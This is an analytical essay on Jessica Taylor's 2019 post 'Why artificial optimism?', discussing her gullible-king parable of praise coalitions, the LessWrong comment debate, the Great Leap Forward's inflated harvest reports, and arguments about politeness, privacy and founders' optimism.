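# Jessica Taylor's "Why artificial optimism?" (2019)

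## The essay and the question it asks

"Why artificial optimism?" is a short essay by Jessica Taylor about why groups of people say their affairs are going better than they are. Taylor posted it on her blog, Unstable Ontology, on 15 July 2019 and linked it on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The LessWrong post has 29 comments and a score of 67 from readers' votes. Some of Taylor's clearest statements of her view are in her replies to those comments.

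Taylor studied computer science at Stanford and became a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on the safety of advanced AI. Its director, Nate Soares, announced in *upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares* that she would start full-time in August 2015. In November, MIRI (2015) publicized her paper on "quantilizers", a proposed safer alternative to software agents that maximize a goal outright. Taylor later wrote that she left partly because she disliked the institute's security policies and cared more about discussing abstract research ideas, and partly because she expected advanced AI to take longer.

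### Five observations

Taylor opens with the remark that optimism bias is well known. She then lists examples and puts the question "Why?" after each. A commenter called Said quoted five of them:

- People often give their own project an unrealistically high chance of succeeding.
- People often avoid looking clearly at horrible things.
- By convention, people answer "How are you doing?" with "well", however they are doing.
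- People often believe that it is good in itself to be happy, where Taylor thinks a person's happiness should track the actual state of affairs.
- People want to suppress criticism more often than they want to suppress praise, and they hold criticism to a higher standard.

Optimism bias is a person's tendency to underestimate how likely bad events are to happen to them. Psychologists use the term in a few related ways. *Components of Unrealistic Optimism of College Students* separates the belief that one is at less risk than other people from the belief that one's own result, such as an exam grade, will be better than some objective standard warrants. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* defines the bias more broadly, as overestimating the likelihood of good outcomes in general and underestimating that of bad ones. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* also uses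 the broader definition. Its examples include a person who underestimates how many marriages end in divorce, and it tells readers to set aside the everyday meanings of "optimism". In all of these definitions, the bias is in someone's estimate of how likely something is.

"Well known" is fair, although researchers have disputed part of the evidence. In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) responded to a claim that people do not revise their beliefs optimistically. They reported three tests that supported the effect, and found that people followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, more closely when the news was good than when it was bad.

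### Said's objection

Said compared Taylor's list with the encyclopedia definition she had linked to, under which the bias makes someone believe that they themselves are less likely to suffer a negative event. He found that the overrated projects and the horrible things fit this definition. The greeting, the belief about happiness and the treatment of criticism seemed to him to fall outside it, and to be three separate phenomena with no common name.

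Taylor replied that the greeting and the suppression of criticism are "optimism bias on a social scale". Social norms appear to be set up so that people express more good than bad, and so socially acceptable beliefs lean the same way. When Said asked what a norm about expression has to do with what a person believes about their own risks, she answered that present circumstances cause future ones, so people who think too well of the present will also expect too much of the future. For example, if somebody criticizes a ship under construction as unsafe and others suppress the criticism, people end up believing that the ship is safer than it is. Taylor also imagined being worried about losing her job and answering "well" when someone asks how she is doing. The socially accepted belief is then that her job is stable, which is false.

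The ship example partly supports Taylor's argument. People who underestimate the chance that a ship will sink are making the kind of error that the wider definition covers, but their minds need not be biased, since they may be reasoning well from evidence that somebody else has filtered. A commenter objected that Taylor seemed to assume people would see accurately if nobody suppressed anything. She replied that more information generally improves judgment, though not always, and that suppressing criticism while letting praise through is a deliberate attempt to distort the audience's estimates.

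Whether the attempt works depends on what the audience knows. Suppose that 20 ships in 100 are unsafe, and that critics, if free to speak, would catch 15 of the 20. A passenger who has heard no criticism of her ship should then put the danger at 5 in 85, or about 6 per cent. If the builders silence the critics, the absence of criticism no longer carries information, and the right figure for every ship is 20 per cent. A passenger who has not heard about the silencing will still think 6 per cent, so she will be too optimistic in the way Taylor describes. If she has heard about it, she will think 20 per cent, and although she has lost a warning she would have wanted, she is not biased toward optimism. Taylor's social bias therefore arises only when the audience does not correct for the missing criticism.

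This is a problem for the example of the worried employee, because everybody knows the convention. If people answer "well" whatever their situation, the answer should not change a listener's opinion of the speaker's prospects. There is some evidence that people do not take one another's cheerfulness at face value. In *It's the end of the world as we know it*, Harford (2026) discusses a decade-old Ipsos MORI poll that compared how many people said they were happy with people's guesses about how many of their compatriots would say so. In South Korea, 90 per cent said they were happy, but the average guess was 24 per cent. Even the highest average guesses, 60 per cent in Canada and Norway, were below the actual figure for Hungary, the least happy country in the data, where 69 per cent called themselves rather or very happy. This evidence is indirect, because guessing how happy one's compatriots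 are is different from judging a particular colleague, and nearly everyone in these countries may have been sincerely happy and merely wrong about the others. Still, the figures give little sign that polite answers have fooled people into thinking everyone is fine.

Said is right about the term. Taylor shows that one-sided talk can cause over-optimistic beliefs in people who do not see through it, but that does not make the talk itself a case of optimism bias. The phrase in her title, "artificial optimism", suits her subject better, since she is describing optimism that people express because of social pressure rather than evidence. The greeting and the treatment of criticism may not be separate phenomena, though, because customs that look quite different can have the same cause. Taylor goes on to propose such a cause in a parable about regional rulers who send their king good news because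 he rewards it.

Said may also have been too quick to set aside overrated projects as ordinary psychology. In *Delusions of Success*, Flyvbjerg (2003) responded to an article in which Dan Lovallo and Daniel Kahneman attributed executives' bad forecasts to optimism. He thought they underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. He and his colleagues had tested technical, economic, psychological and political explanations for errors in cost and demand forecasts for large transport projects, and the political explanations fitted best. He wrote that a forecast adjusted under political pressure is deception, not optimism. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) also distinguishes "strategic misrepresentation", which is deliberate, from optimism bias, which is not. When researchers ask forecasters why their forecasts went wrong, they mention strategic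 misrepresentation but not optimism bias as a main cause. Psychologists can reply that people would not notice their own bias. But if Flyvbjerg is even partly right, much of what looks like private overconfidence about projects is social, and Taylor's question applies to it too.

### What people do and what people say

Another commenter asked Taylor how a kingdom full of scheming rulers could be the same phenomenon as one person saying "I'm fine". Her answer is the most exact version of her claim. She distinguishes implicit beliefs, the expectations that drive a person's actions, from explicit narratives, the accounts of events that drive what they say. She claims that the narratives lean toward things going well. If the worried employee says "well" at the office but spends her evenings applying for other jobs, her narrative is more cheerful than her implicit belief.

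The employee may know she is lying, or she may have talked herself into the cheerful version and half believe it while she fills in the applications. Taylor allows for both, and for mixtures of the two, since either would produce speech that is rosier than conduct. This makes Taylor's claim easier to defend, because an observer can compare what people say with what they do without knowing what they think. But the claim doesn't help in choosing a remedy. Flyvbjerg thinks the difference between lying and delusion matters a good deal in practice, because executives who distort their estimates under pressure from their organization will be harder to move toward realism than executives who are involuntarily deluded.

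Philosophers have discussed a similar puzzle. In *Believing in Shmeliefs*, Levy considers the suggestion that people who say the Earth is flat do not believe it and have mistaken something they imagine for a belief. He argues that some of these people are insincere, and that the oddity of what the others believe explains much of the evidence without a special state of mind. His argument is a useful check on Taylor's scheme, because a gap between speech and action does not by itself establish self-deception, and insincerity is often enough to explain it.

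People can also express optimism without deceiving anybody. *Believing In*, a later LessWrong post, compares ordinary beliefs to bets on outcomes that the belief does not affect, and "believing in" something to backing a Kickstarter project, which helps bring the outcome about. The post describes an early test session at CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. The organizers asked volunteers to write down something they believed, expecting predictions, and got answers such as "the environment" and "kindness". A founder who tells her staff that the company is going to make it may be doing much the same, pledging her effort and asking for theirs. By Taylor's definitions her statement is an optimistic explicit narrative, though it misleads only people who take it for a forecast.

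One reader said they had forgotten that the parable was about several people and had read it as a description of one mind. In that reading, the competitors are parts of the mind, each with its own predictions. Parts that claim high confidence beat parts that claim less, and gradually replace perceptions that may have been more accurate. When the person asks themselves what is true, they get only the confident answers. The reader thought this might explain why people are more often overconfident than underconfident, and noted that moral teachers have nearly always urged humility rather than confidence.

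A commenter suggested that the link between individual and group optimism depends on seeing the mind as many agents. Taylor disagreed. She replied that each ruler in the parable wants to keep up a good impression of himself, and that the rulers also coordinate to praise one another. She granted that one could describe self-deception as the work of several agents in one head, but saw no need to, since a person's explicit beliefs might be a construct and not an agent. The commenter found her account plausible but thought other models were possible.

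If confident parts of the mind crowd out cautious ones, people should be overconfident even when they are alone. If Taylor is right, people should talk more optimistically than they act, especially when they stand to gain from such talk. Both could be true. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* reports that researchers have observed optimism bias in rats, bees and fish, and no one thinks bees are trying to make a good impression. Some optimism evidently arises without any pressure to speak well of things, so Taylor's explanation can add to the psychological one but cannot replace it.

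### The dispute about happiness

The observation about happiness differs from the others in the list because it concerns what people value. Taylor thinks happiness serves to register how well things have gone lately and whether they are going better than expected. She calls raising it regardless of the facts "wireheading", after the idea of wiring a brain's reward center to a switch. She conceded to Said that this example differs from her others. On her view, people who value happiness for its own sake are not showing optimism bias, but they talk as if one ought to have it. Said found this speculative and thought it a poor example of the bias.

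A different commenter challenged the premise, arguing that a person's happiness is one of the most important parts of the actual state of affairs. The commenter agreed that it can be worth being unhappy for a while to be happier later, but held that being happier is better, all else equal. Taylor compared this view to thinking that the score is what matters in a game, though she was not sure the analogy was convincing by itself. She argued that happiness is a simple quantity, and that it would be strange for something so simple to have much value of its own. Evolution, she added, would have had no reason to make animals care about such a quantity except as a sign of how well they were doing. The commenter replied, "My utility function is not inclusive genetic fitness." Taylor answered that she had offered evolution as a puzzle, not as a moral argument.

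Taylor and the critic came closest to the root of their disagreement when Taylor said she wanted conditions in the universe to be good for living things and their feelings to follow, so that if conditions were bad, it would be better for them to be sad. The critic asked what "good conditions" could mean other than conditions that give those beings good experiences. If feelings are good when they match good conditions, and conditions are good when they produce good feelings, the definitions are circular. The critic would avoid this by treating good feelings as good in themselves. Taylor admitted that she had no great theory. She suggested that people can be wrong about the quality of their own experience, and that anyone who starts from pleasure would need to correct their judgments to fit everything else they know. She added that meditation had probably influenced her opinions by making the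 pleasantness of an experience seem less important to her than its variety and coherence. The critic's argument is stronger here, since Taylor never says what makes conditions good if experiences do not. Her point about information still holds, because a feeling can be good in itself and also be useful information about a person's conditions, which they lose if they force themselves to feel good.

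Taylor's explanation of artificial optimism does not depend on the remark about happiness in her list, because it rests on the rewards that good reports bring. *narrative optimism vs epistemic optimism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends being emotionally content but permanently dissatisfied intellectually. It contrasts this with "epistemic optimism", in which people feel better by convincing themselves that bad things do not exist or are not really bad. Someone can follow the post's advice, and think happiness is the only good, without misreporting anything. A person who agrees with Taylor about happiness still has a motive to exaggerate if good reports are rewarded.

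## The parable of the gullible king

Taylor uses a parable to explain how this motive can take over a whole society. A king's vassals rule the regions of his kingdom and depend on him for land and resources. He learns how the regions are doing from the reports they send him, which describe particular events and sum up how well things are going. The king is gullible and usually believes the reports unless they are too outlandish.

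### From honest reports to universal praise

The king's policy is sensible at first. When he thinks a region is doing well, he gives its vassal more resources and territory and encourages other vassals to copy it. When he thinks a region is doing badly, and not just because of a temporary crisis, he takes resources and territory away and may replace the vassal. Good practices spread as long as the reports are honest.

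Then some vassals begin to exaggerate their own success and denigrate other regions. The king rewards them and holds them up as models. He cannot tell which of their practices made them look successful, so he ends up encouraging everyone to copy the lying along with the rest.

Once everyone lies, each vassal wants to run down the others without being run down himself. Vassals therefore form alliances, which Taylor calls praise coalitions. Members promise to say only good things about one another's regions and keep denigrating everyone else. Because the praise is false, they also have to hide the facts, so it becomes rude to reveal bad news and an invasion of privacy to look for it. Meanwhile, conditions get worse in almost every region. When the king visits, the vassals show him Potemkin villages, sham settlements built to impress visitors.

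Eventually one coalition absorbs the rest. Vassals now praise each other by convention and punish anyone who doesn't. Taylor grants that they also share an interest in their regions actually doing well, which keeps the praise from becoming too excessive and leads them to sometimes accept criticism.

Scott Alexander's earlier parable, *Hansonian Optimism* on Slate Star Codex, uses a good king whose viziers lie to him as a picture of one person's mind. Alexander argues that people can be good at heart even when their actions look selfish. In Taylor's parable, the liars are separate people competing for the king's favor, and she asks how their lying spreads rather than whether the king is good.

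### A numerical illustration

Taylor describes praise coalitions as positive-sum locally and zero-sum globally. An arrangement is positive-sum if its members gain more in total than they lose, and zero-sum if one person's gain is always another's loss. An example with invented numbers shows how a coalition can be both.

Suppose three regions, A, B and C, all have a true quality of 10. The king scores each region based on what the vassals say, and divides 300 units of resources in proportion to the scores. A vassal who lies can add 2 to his own region's score and subtract 1 from each rival's. If he allies with a rival, he adds 1 to that rival's score instead of subtracting 1.

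| What the vassals do | Scores of A, B, C | Units for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| All tell the truth | 10, 10, 10 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Only A lies | 12, 9, 9 | 120, 90, 90 |
| All lie and denigrate one another | 10, 10, 10 | 100, 100, 100 |
| A and B praise each other | 12, 12, 10 | 106, 106, 88 |
| All praise one another | 14, 14, 14 | 100, 100, 100 |

The first liar does well, but his advantage disappears when the others copy him. A and B can then gain about 6 units each by forming a coalition. C loses about 12, so the kingdom gains nothing. If C joins too, all three have higher scores but the same resources they started with.

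In this example, letting C into the alliance would reduce A and B from 106 units each to 100, so they have no reason to do it unless they risk being replaced. Suppose true quality falls to 6 in every region and the king replaces any vassal who scores below 9. If the vassals denigrate one another, they all score 6 and lose their posts. If only A and B are allies, they score 8 and C scores 6, so the king still replaces all three. If all three praise one another, they score 10 and keep their posts. Praising one another brings the three vassals no extra resources, but it hides a decline that would otherwise have led the king to replace them.

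The example also shows why the winning coalition has to punish its critics. When every region has quality 10, A gets about 111 units if he breaks the agreement and denigrates B and C while they continue to praise him. If they respond by denigrating him and still praise each other, he gets only 88. A vassal who expects that response will probably keep quiet, even about true faults.

Universal praise does more harm than an example with equally good regions suggests. Suppose three regions have true qualities of 12, 9 and 6. Honest reports would give them 133, 100 and 67 units. If universal praise raises every score by 4, the shares become 123, 100 and 77. The king still ranks the regions correctly, but 10 units have moved from the best region to the worst. If some vassals are better liars than others, he may get the ranking wrong too.

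### Pity and doomsaying

Vassals can also claim resources by reporting bad news. Two of the strategies Taylor describes are pity, in which a vassal says that his own region is doing badly but can be fixed, and doomsaying, in which he says the same of the whole kingdom. The king takes resources away from regions that he thinks have lasting problems, so a vassal who wants help has to persuade him that the trouble is temporary, or at least that money would cure it.

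Taylor thinks the praise coalition keeps these strategies within limits, which makes sense. If C persuades the king to set aside 30 of the 300 units for his relief, and the king divides the rest equally, C gets 120 and his neighbors get 90 each, so they have good reason to resent a successful appeal. Doomsaying offends them more directly, since a vassal who says the whole kingdom is in trouble implies that their cheerful reports are false. The king is also likely to find one gloomy report outlandish when all the others are glowing.

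### What the parable depends on

Taylor's results rest on a fixed pool of resources, weak checking, and rewards that follow reports. Changing any one of these changes the outcome.

If the pool is not fixed, the king might pay 10 units for every point of credited score. A and B would then get 120 each from their alliance, and C would still get 100. If all three vassals joined the coalition, each would get 140, and the king would pay 420 units instead of 300. Praise would then be positive-sum for the vassals, at the expense of whoever funds the treasury. The vassals would still gain by exaggerating, but they would have no reason to denigrate one another, because lowering a rival's score would not raise anyone else's payment.

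The king's gullibility is essential to Taylor's story. If he can check the reports, lying becomes risky. He may not need inspectors if he knows that every score includes 4 points of false praise, because he can subtract them, like the ship's passenger who has heard about the silenced critics. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which a worker slants his reports toward his supervisor's opinions. The supervisor allows for this, so her decisions are not systematically biased, although some information is lost.

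The parable produces artificial optimism because the king rewards good news. If he gave most to the regions that seemed worst off, appealing for pity would become the main strategy and the kingdom would fill with artificial pessimism. If he gave every region 100 units whatever its vassal wrote, nobody would gain by lying, but he would lose the benefit of sending resources where they do the most good.

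### The Great Leap Forward

A commenter on Taylor's essay was reminded of the Great Leap Forward, the campaign Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to industrialize China rapidly. A famine followed from 1959 to 1961 and killed between 16 and 30 million people, according to estimates that Fan and colleagues cite. The commenter said that crop reports passed through several levels of government, and officials at each level exaggerated slightly, until the leaders at the top believed all was well while millions were dying.

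Officials certainly exaggerated. Fan and colleagues compare the 1958 harvests that 22 provinces reported with later estimates of the actual harvests. Every province over-reported, Jilin by the least at 13 per cent, Sichuan by 100 per cent and Shandong by 308 per cent. Small exaggerations can explain Jilin's figure, since five levels of government adding 2.5 per cent each would be enough. Each level would have had to add almost a third to reach Shandong's.

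Some of the largest exaggerations came from low-level officials. In June 1958 village officials in a Henan commune claimed a record wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare, and other places hurried to claim more. By September, claims for rice had reached the equivalent of some 450 tonnes per hectare, which Taylor's king would presumably have found outlandish.

The leaders in Beijing doubted some of what they heard. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for local exaggeration when he sent Mao an estimate of 425 million tons for the national harvest. He guaranteed at least 375 million. According to a later recalculation, it was 200 million. Tan knew that he had to discount the reports but not by how much, and he had little to check them against. The government had closed the private grain markets, so prices could not reveal a shortage. It also controlled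 the press, and local officials staged the leaders' inspection tours. The head of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial directors to report whatever would please their provincial leaders and to keep the real figures in case Beijing later asked for them.

Mao was worried enough about a surplus to propose sowing less grain. The sown area fell by about 10 per cent in 1959, and net exports of grain that year were the highest of the 1950s and 1960s. To find out who knew about the famine, Fan and colleagues compared two flows of grain in provincial data for 1954 to 1966. Beijing decided how much each province had to send away, while from 1958 provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. The researchers measured the severity of the famine by the fall in harvests, the number of births, and two measures of deaths.

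In 1959 and 1960 the harder-hit provinces sold more grain back to their villages. Beijing did not take less from those provinces until 1961, and in 1959 it tended to take more. Provincial officials evidently knew about the shortage and acted on it, even though their reports concealed it. Taylor describes this gap between implicit beliefs and explicit narratives.

The inference about Beijing is less secure, because it assumes that the leaders would have sent help if they had known. Fan and colleagues point out that they had done so before. After floods in 1954, they cut Hubei's required deliveries from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons and sent the province 0.45 million tons. But a few reports of shortages reached Beijing in 1959. The leaders told local officials to solve the problem themselves, and some months later the officials answered that it was under control. The leaders may therefore have preferred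 not to look further. Mao seems to have looked harder after October 1960, when he learned of mass deaths in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan. He asked his own guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

Some economists think lying played a smaller role in the famine. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, Meng, Qian and Yared calculate that food production in 1959 was almost three times what the population needed to survive, and that regions producing more food per person had higher death rates. They attribute this to a planned economy in which the government could not easily collect new information or respond to it. Fan and colleagues reply that the system had responded to bad harvests in other years and failed to do so only in 1959 and 1960. The two explanations are compatible, since a government that is slow to collect information is also easier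 to deceive.

### Who gained from the lies in China

Taylor's king sends resources to regions that report success, whereas the Chinese government took grain from such regions. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) explains that the government required local officials to collect 80 to 90 per cent of the surplus grain, so an official who reported a huge harvest raised the amount his farmers had to hand over. When the grain did not exist, officials accused the farmers of hiding it and searched their homes.

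Even so, officials had personal reasons to exaggerate. Mao promoted supporters such as Ke Qingshi and purged cautious officials, among them the leader of Henan, Pan Fusheng. In 1959 he also purged his defense minister, Peng Dehuai, who had criticized the campaign and the false reports. Using records of victims in about 1,400 counties, He and Wu studied the effect of an earlier purge, the Anti-rightist Campaign of 1957 and 1958. They compared a county at the upper quartile, with 226 victims, to one at the lower quartile, with 55. During the Great Leap Forward, the county with more victims was 11 percentage points more likely to be left with too little grain for subsistence, and its predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand instead of 26.

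He and Wu also found that counties with more victims were more likely to announce spectacular harvests in *People's Daily*, the party newspaper. The difference is small, about 2 percentage points for the same comparison, and two of their four estimates are statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The evidence that purges led to deaths is stronger than the evidence that they did so by making officials lie.

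It is harder to establish whether exaggeration advanced anyone's career. A much-cited 2011 article by James Kung and Shuo Chen on career incentives during the famine is no longer safe to rely on. In a notice about it, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2023), the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compared full and alternate members of the party's Central Committee who ranked close to the dividing line, and found that their status affected how much grain they procured. This suggests that ambition influenced officials' conduct, but it does not show that the officials who exaggerated most were promoted.

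The Chinese case supports the part of the parable about rewards. Officials who depended on a superior's good opinion sent him good news, even when their regions lost grain as a result. Taylor's vassals have a stake in how their regions are doing, but many Chinese officials seem to have cared more about avoiding a purge. That may be why the harm to their regions did so little to restrain them.

The part about praise coalitions has much less support. Fan and colleagues describe officials competing to outdo one another's harvests, but nothing like an agreement to praise other regions. No local official volunteered the news of the mass famine, but fear of Mao is enough to explain that silence. People can produce artificial optimism on an enormous scale without forming a coalition if each has his own reason to lie.

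Another suggestion in the comments was that kingdoms eventually correct themselves. False reports prevent a gullible king from dealing with a crisis, the people rebel, and someone less gullible takes his place. Something like the first half of this happened in China. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months of 1961 in his home region and saw the famine for himself. The government then reversed most of its policies, and Mao faced unprecedented criticism at a party meeting in 1962. Liu largely sidelined him, but four years later Mao launched the Cultural Revolution to remove Liu from power.

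## Politeness, privacy and the case for false optimism

In the parable, the vassals call bad news rude and curiosity an invasion of privacy because both threaten their false reports. Taylor thinks real politeness and privacy work in much the same way, and are largely about maintaining impressions, especially good ones, by "coordinating against the revelation of truth". Several readers disputed this claim, and others doubted that false optimism is a problem.

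### Three explanations of manners

One commenter gave the example of hiring a plumber. The customer wants to describe the problem, answer a few questions, get the pipes fixed and pay, without a long philosophical discussion or the plumber's views on the decor. The commenter compared professional manners to an API, the fixed set of requests through which one computer program uses another. Manners narrow what people may say, which makes a transaction predictable and limits how badly it can go. The commenter agreed that a good deal of politeness also protects impressions, but thought the wish to keep things simple explains much of the same behavior.

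The commenter clone of saturn offered a moral explanation. People disagree about what is good and bad, and anyone who knowingly lets another person get away with something bad becomes bad too. If people hide the truth from one another, they can work together instead of fighting all the time.

Taylor rejected the premise. She argued that even if eating meat is wrong, forcing everyone to stop isn't necessarily right, because coercion also does harm. In her view, ethics is often about avoiding destructive conflicts, so a rule of punishing every wrong would itself be unethical. Another reader thought this missed the point, because most people do believe that tolerating a wrong makes them complicit, and that belief alone gives everyone a reason to keep up a good impression.

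The moral explanation also got a fuller defense, on the grounds that an ethical system survives only if its followers can hold the people around them to its rules. Vegetarians are too few to punish meat-eaters, but they can prefer one another's company. They can also ask less of people they deal with at a distance, such as trading partners, who need only follow commercial law. But a vegetarian's friends may take such dealings as approval of everything the partner does. The easiest way to avoid this is to respect the partner's privacy and not find out what the partner does.

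Taylor replied that vegetarians do know what other people eat, and that they have a truce with meat-eaters under which it is impolite to call someone else's diet unethical. She agreed that mild rewards and penalties, such as choosing one's company, are usually necessary for ethical principles to last.

Her reply refutes the idea that people must literally stay ignorant, but they may still benefit from keeping a fact from becoming common knowledge. Two people have common knowledge of a fact when both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes an experiment in which participants chose whether to coordinate with a butcher on making hot dogs. About 10 per cent did so when only they knew the day's price, just under half when they had weaker forms of shared knowledge, and about 90 per cent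 when the price was common knowledge. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that people sometimes avoid common knowledge to preserve a relationship. A meat-eater may guess what a vegetarian colleague thinks of his lunch, but neither of them has to do anything about it until she says it aloud.

The three explanations overlap, but they make different predictions about what people will find rude. The table shows what each would predict if it were the whole explanation.

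| Situation | Protecting impressions | Keeping dealings simple | Avoiding moral quarrels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plumber compliments the customer's kitchen | Polite | Out of place | Polite |
| A plumber says a colleague's repair is unsafe | Rude | Polite | Polite |
| An employee talks happily about her politics | Polite | Out of place | Rude |

Most customers would probably enjoy the compliment and resent an equally brief criticism, which supports Taylor's view. But many people dislike even cheerful political talk at work, as clone of saturn's view would suggest. The unsafe repair is the most important case because silence there harms the customer. A researcher could test whether plumbers who rely on one another for referrals are slower to report bad work than plumbers who don't, as they should be if Taylor is right.

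Privacy fits Taylor's claim less well than politeness does. People keep large salaries and inheritances private, as well as debts, even though sharing the good news would improve the impression they make. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter imagined a custom of exchanging bank balances and recent medical histories whenever two people meet. Everyone would know more, but it seems unfair to accuse people who decline of working against clarity.

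*The logic of indirect speech* describes two theories of why people speak indirectly, both of which treat conversation as pure cooperation. The philosopher H. P. Grice held that speakers cooperate to exchange information efficiently, which is close to the plumber example. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson argued that they cooperate to maintain "face", meaning esteem and autonomy. The article instead draws on evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread when one party's success depends on what others do. Taylor's account also needs more than pure cooperation, because two vassals who flatter each other cooperate at the expense of the king and of the regions outside their alliance.

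### Would anyone start a company without it?

Some readers defended false optimism itself. One asked how anyone knows it is a problem, since people can rarely predict well and the proper level of optimism is unclear. This reader thought optimism is often the only way to start an ambitious project, because a realist would leave things as they are. Another wrote that most new businesses fail within three years, but that without founders who overrate their chances, there would be far fewer businesses and everyone would be worse off in the long run.

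The figure is wrong for the United States. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 61.4 per cent of private-sector establishments that opened in the year to March 2013 were still operating after three years, 50.6 per cent after five years, and 34.7 per cent after ten. Even in mining and oil and gas extraction, the industry with the lowest survival rate, slightly more than half lasted three years. Establishments include new branches of old companies, but newer figures for firms are similar. Rim (2025), in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*, reports that 51.6 per cent of private firms founded in March 2019 were operating five years later.

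The claim is closer to the truth in Britain, where the Office for National Statistics found that 38.4 per cent of businesses born in 2019 survived for five years. If British closures followed the same timing as American ones, about half would have survived for three. Not every closure is a failure, since some owners retire or find something better to do.

The argument depends on whether realistic founders would give up, not on the exact figure. Suppose a venture costs $100,000 and has a one-in-three chance of returning $450,000, and otherwise returns nothing. On average it returns $150,000, so a founder who can afford the risk has good reason to start it even if she knows it will probably fail.

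The founder may still refuse because of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A reader suggested that optimism might be a cultural reaction to such biases, so that removing the optimism but not the biases would move people further from the truth. If the founder counts losses double, a one-in-three chance of gaining $350,000 is worth about $117,000 to her, while a two-in-three chance of losing $100,000 feels like a loss of about $133,000, so she turns down a good venture. If she wrongly thinks her chance of success is 40 per cent, the figures become $140,000 and $120,000, and she goes ahead.

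But the two errors cancel out only if they are about the right size. Suppose a second venture has the same cost and the same chance of success, but returns only $270,000 if it succeeds, so it loses $10,000 on average. The founder who believes in a 40 per cent chance still turns it down, while one who believes in a 60 per cent chance accepts it. In Taylor's kingdom, nothing makes the exaggeration match the loss aversion, because the vassals exaggerate as much as the king will believe and the coalition will allow.

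### Effort, and who bears the cost

Readers also argued that optimism makes people try harder, because someone who expects a good day is more likely to do things that make it good. One commenter thought that Potemkin villages, in moderation, can encourage people, and that many of the Soviet Union's fake statistics served this purpose. Some evidence links optimism to effort. In *Optimism, Information, and Optimal Disinformation*, Foster and Frijters (2012) argue that over-optimism affects people's choices, not just what they say. They used survey data to test predictions about work effort and concern for the future. Their model also accounts for the downsides of self-delusion.

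False statistics can also reduce effort. During the Great Leap Forward, inflated harvest reports led Mao to worry about a surplus and propose sowing less grain.

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti gives a more careful defense of some irrational beliefs, which she calls "epistemically innocent" because they bring significant benefits in knowledge or understanding that the person could not otherwise have had. For example, a student who overrates her talent for mathematics on poor evidence may keep studying after failing an exam, when a realistic view would have led her to give up, and so learn more.

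This defends the student's belief, whereas Taylor is mainly concerned with what people tell others. A vassal who knows his region is failing gains no motivation from reporting that it is flourishing. If he believes his own report, he may work harder, but the king will still send resources to the wrong place. The optimism benefits the believer but harms whoever relies on the report. A founder can often stay motivated without misleading her investors by being as hopeful as she likes while she works and telling them the ordinary success rate for ventures like hers.

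One commenter thought a vassal's lie could do good if the vassal used the extra resources to rebuild their struggling region. That is possible, but if the total is fixed, those resources come from other regions, and the king cannot tell whether those regions need them more. The commenter also questioned the king's policy of giving the most to regions that are already doing well. If that policy is the problem, the solution is a better policy, because lying helps the best liars rather than the neediest regions.

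False optimism can do great harm to others. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the investigating board concluded that NASA's "optimistic organizational thinking undermined effective decision-making". Good intentions may not do much to prevent such harm. *Behind every overconfident leader might be a rational sycophant*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, describes work by game theorists on two kinds of adviser who tell leaders what they want to hear. Some flatter to stay in favor, while "rational sycophants" do it after weighing the pros and cons, for instance when they play down a possibly fatal flaw in a spacecraft. The researchers found that the rational sycophants may cause the greater catastrophes.

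### The detective in the kingdom

Taylor ends her essay by imagining a detective who is at least partly aware of the kingdom's true condition and of what distorts the reports. She asks what options he has if he wants to fix the situation, or at least reduce the harm.

A commenter thought he should first ask two questions from *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's book about why societies leave obvious problems unsolved. The first is whether anyone can take advantage of the apparent irrationality, and the second is what fraction of the population would have to cooperate to improve matters. He concluded that if neither question has a clear answer, the situation is less irrational than it seems, and artificial optimism is the best policy under the circumstances.

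Another commenter replied that if nobody can exploit the situation and many people would have to cooperate to change it, the kingdom may be in a bad Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no one can do better by changing only their own behavior, though the outcome may be bad for everyone. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which *Defecting by Accident* explains with two prisoners interrogated separately. Each serves one year if both keep silent and three years if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves five years. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve three years instead of one. The replying commenter thought the first commenter was telling people to confess, when Taylor was asking how to get out of the dilemma.

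The earlier example of three regions becomes a prisoner's dilemma if any lying makes the king's decisions worse and leaves every region 10 units worse off. If all the vassals are honest, each gets 100. A lone liar gets 120 less 10, or 110, so each is tempted to lie. When all three lie and denigrate one another, each gets 90, and a vassal who returns to honesty alone gets only 70.

The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma fits the early stage of the parable better than the end. Prisoners who both confess would prefer that both had kept silent, but vassals in a universal praise coalition may not regret their choice, because the praise protects their posts. They are more like companies that have agreed to keep prices high, while the king and his subjects are the ones who want a way out. The detective therefore cannot count on the vassals to welcome reform, even if he finds a way to coordinate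 it.

The first commenter replied that they wanted to find out whether exploitation was possible, not to recommend it. Someone who sees one overvalued house usually can't profit from knowing it. If there is a way to profit, the equilibrium is shallow, and the next step is to work out where the system would go if disturbed, because it might end up somewhere worse. The commenter gave the example of revolution, which they said makes life worse for everyone for years or decades, while gradual reform has done better.

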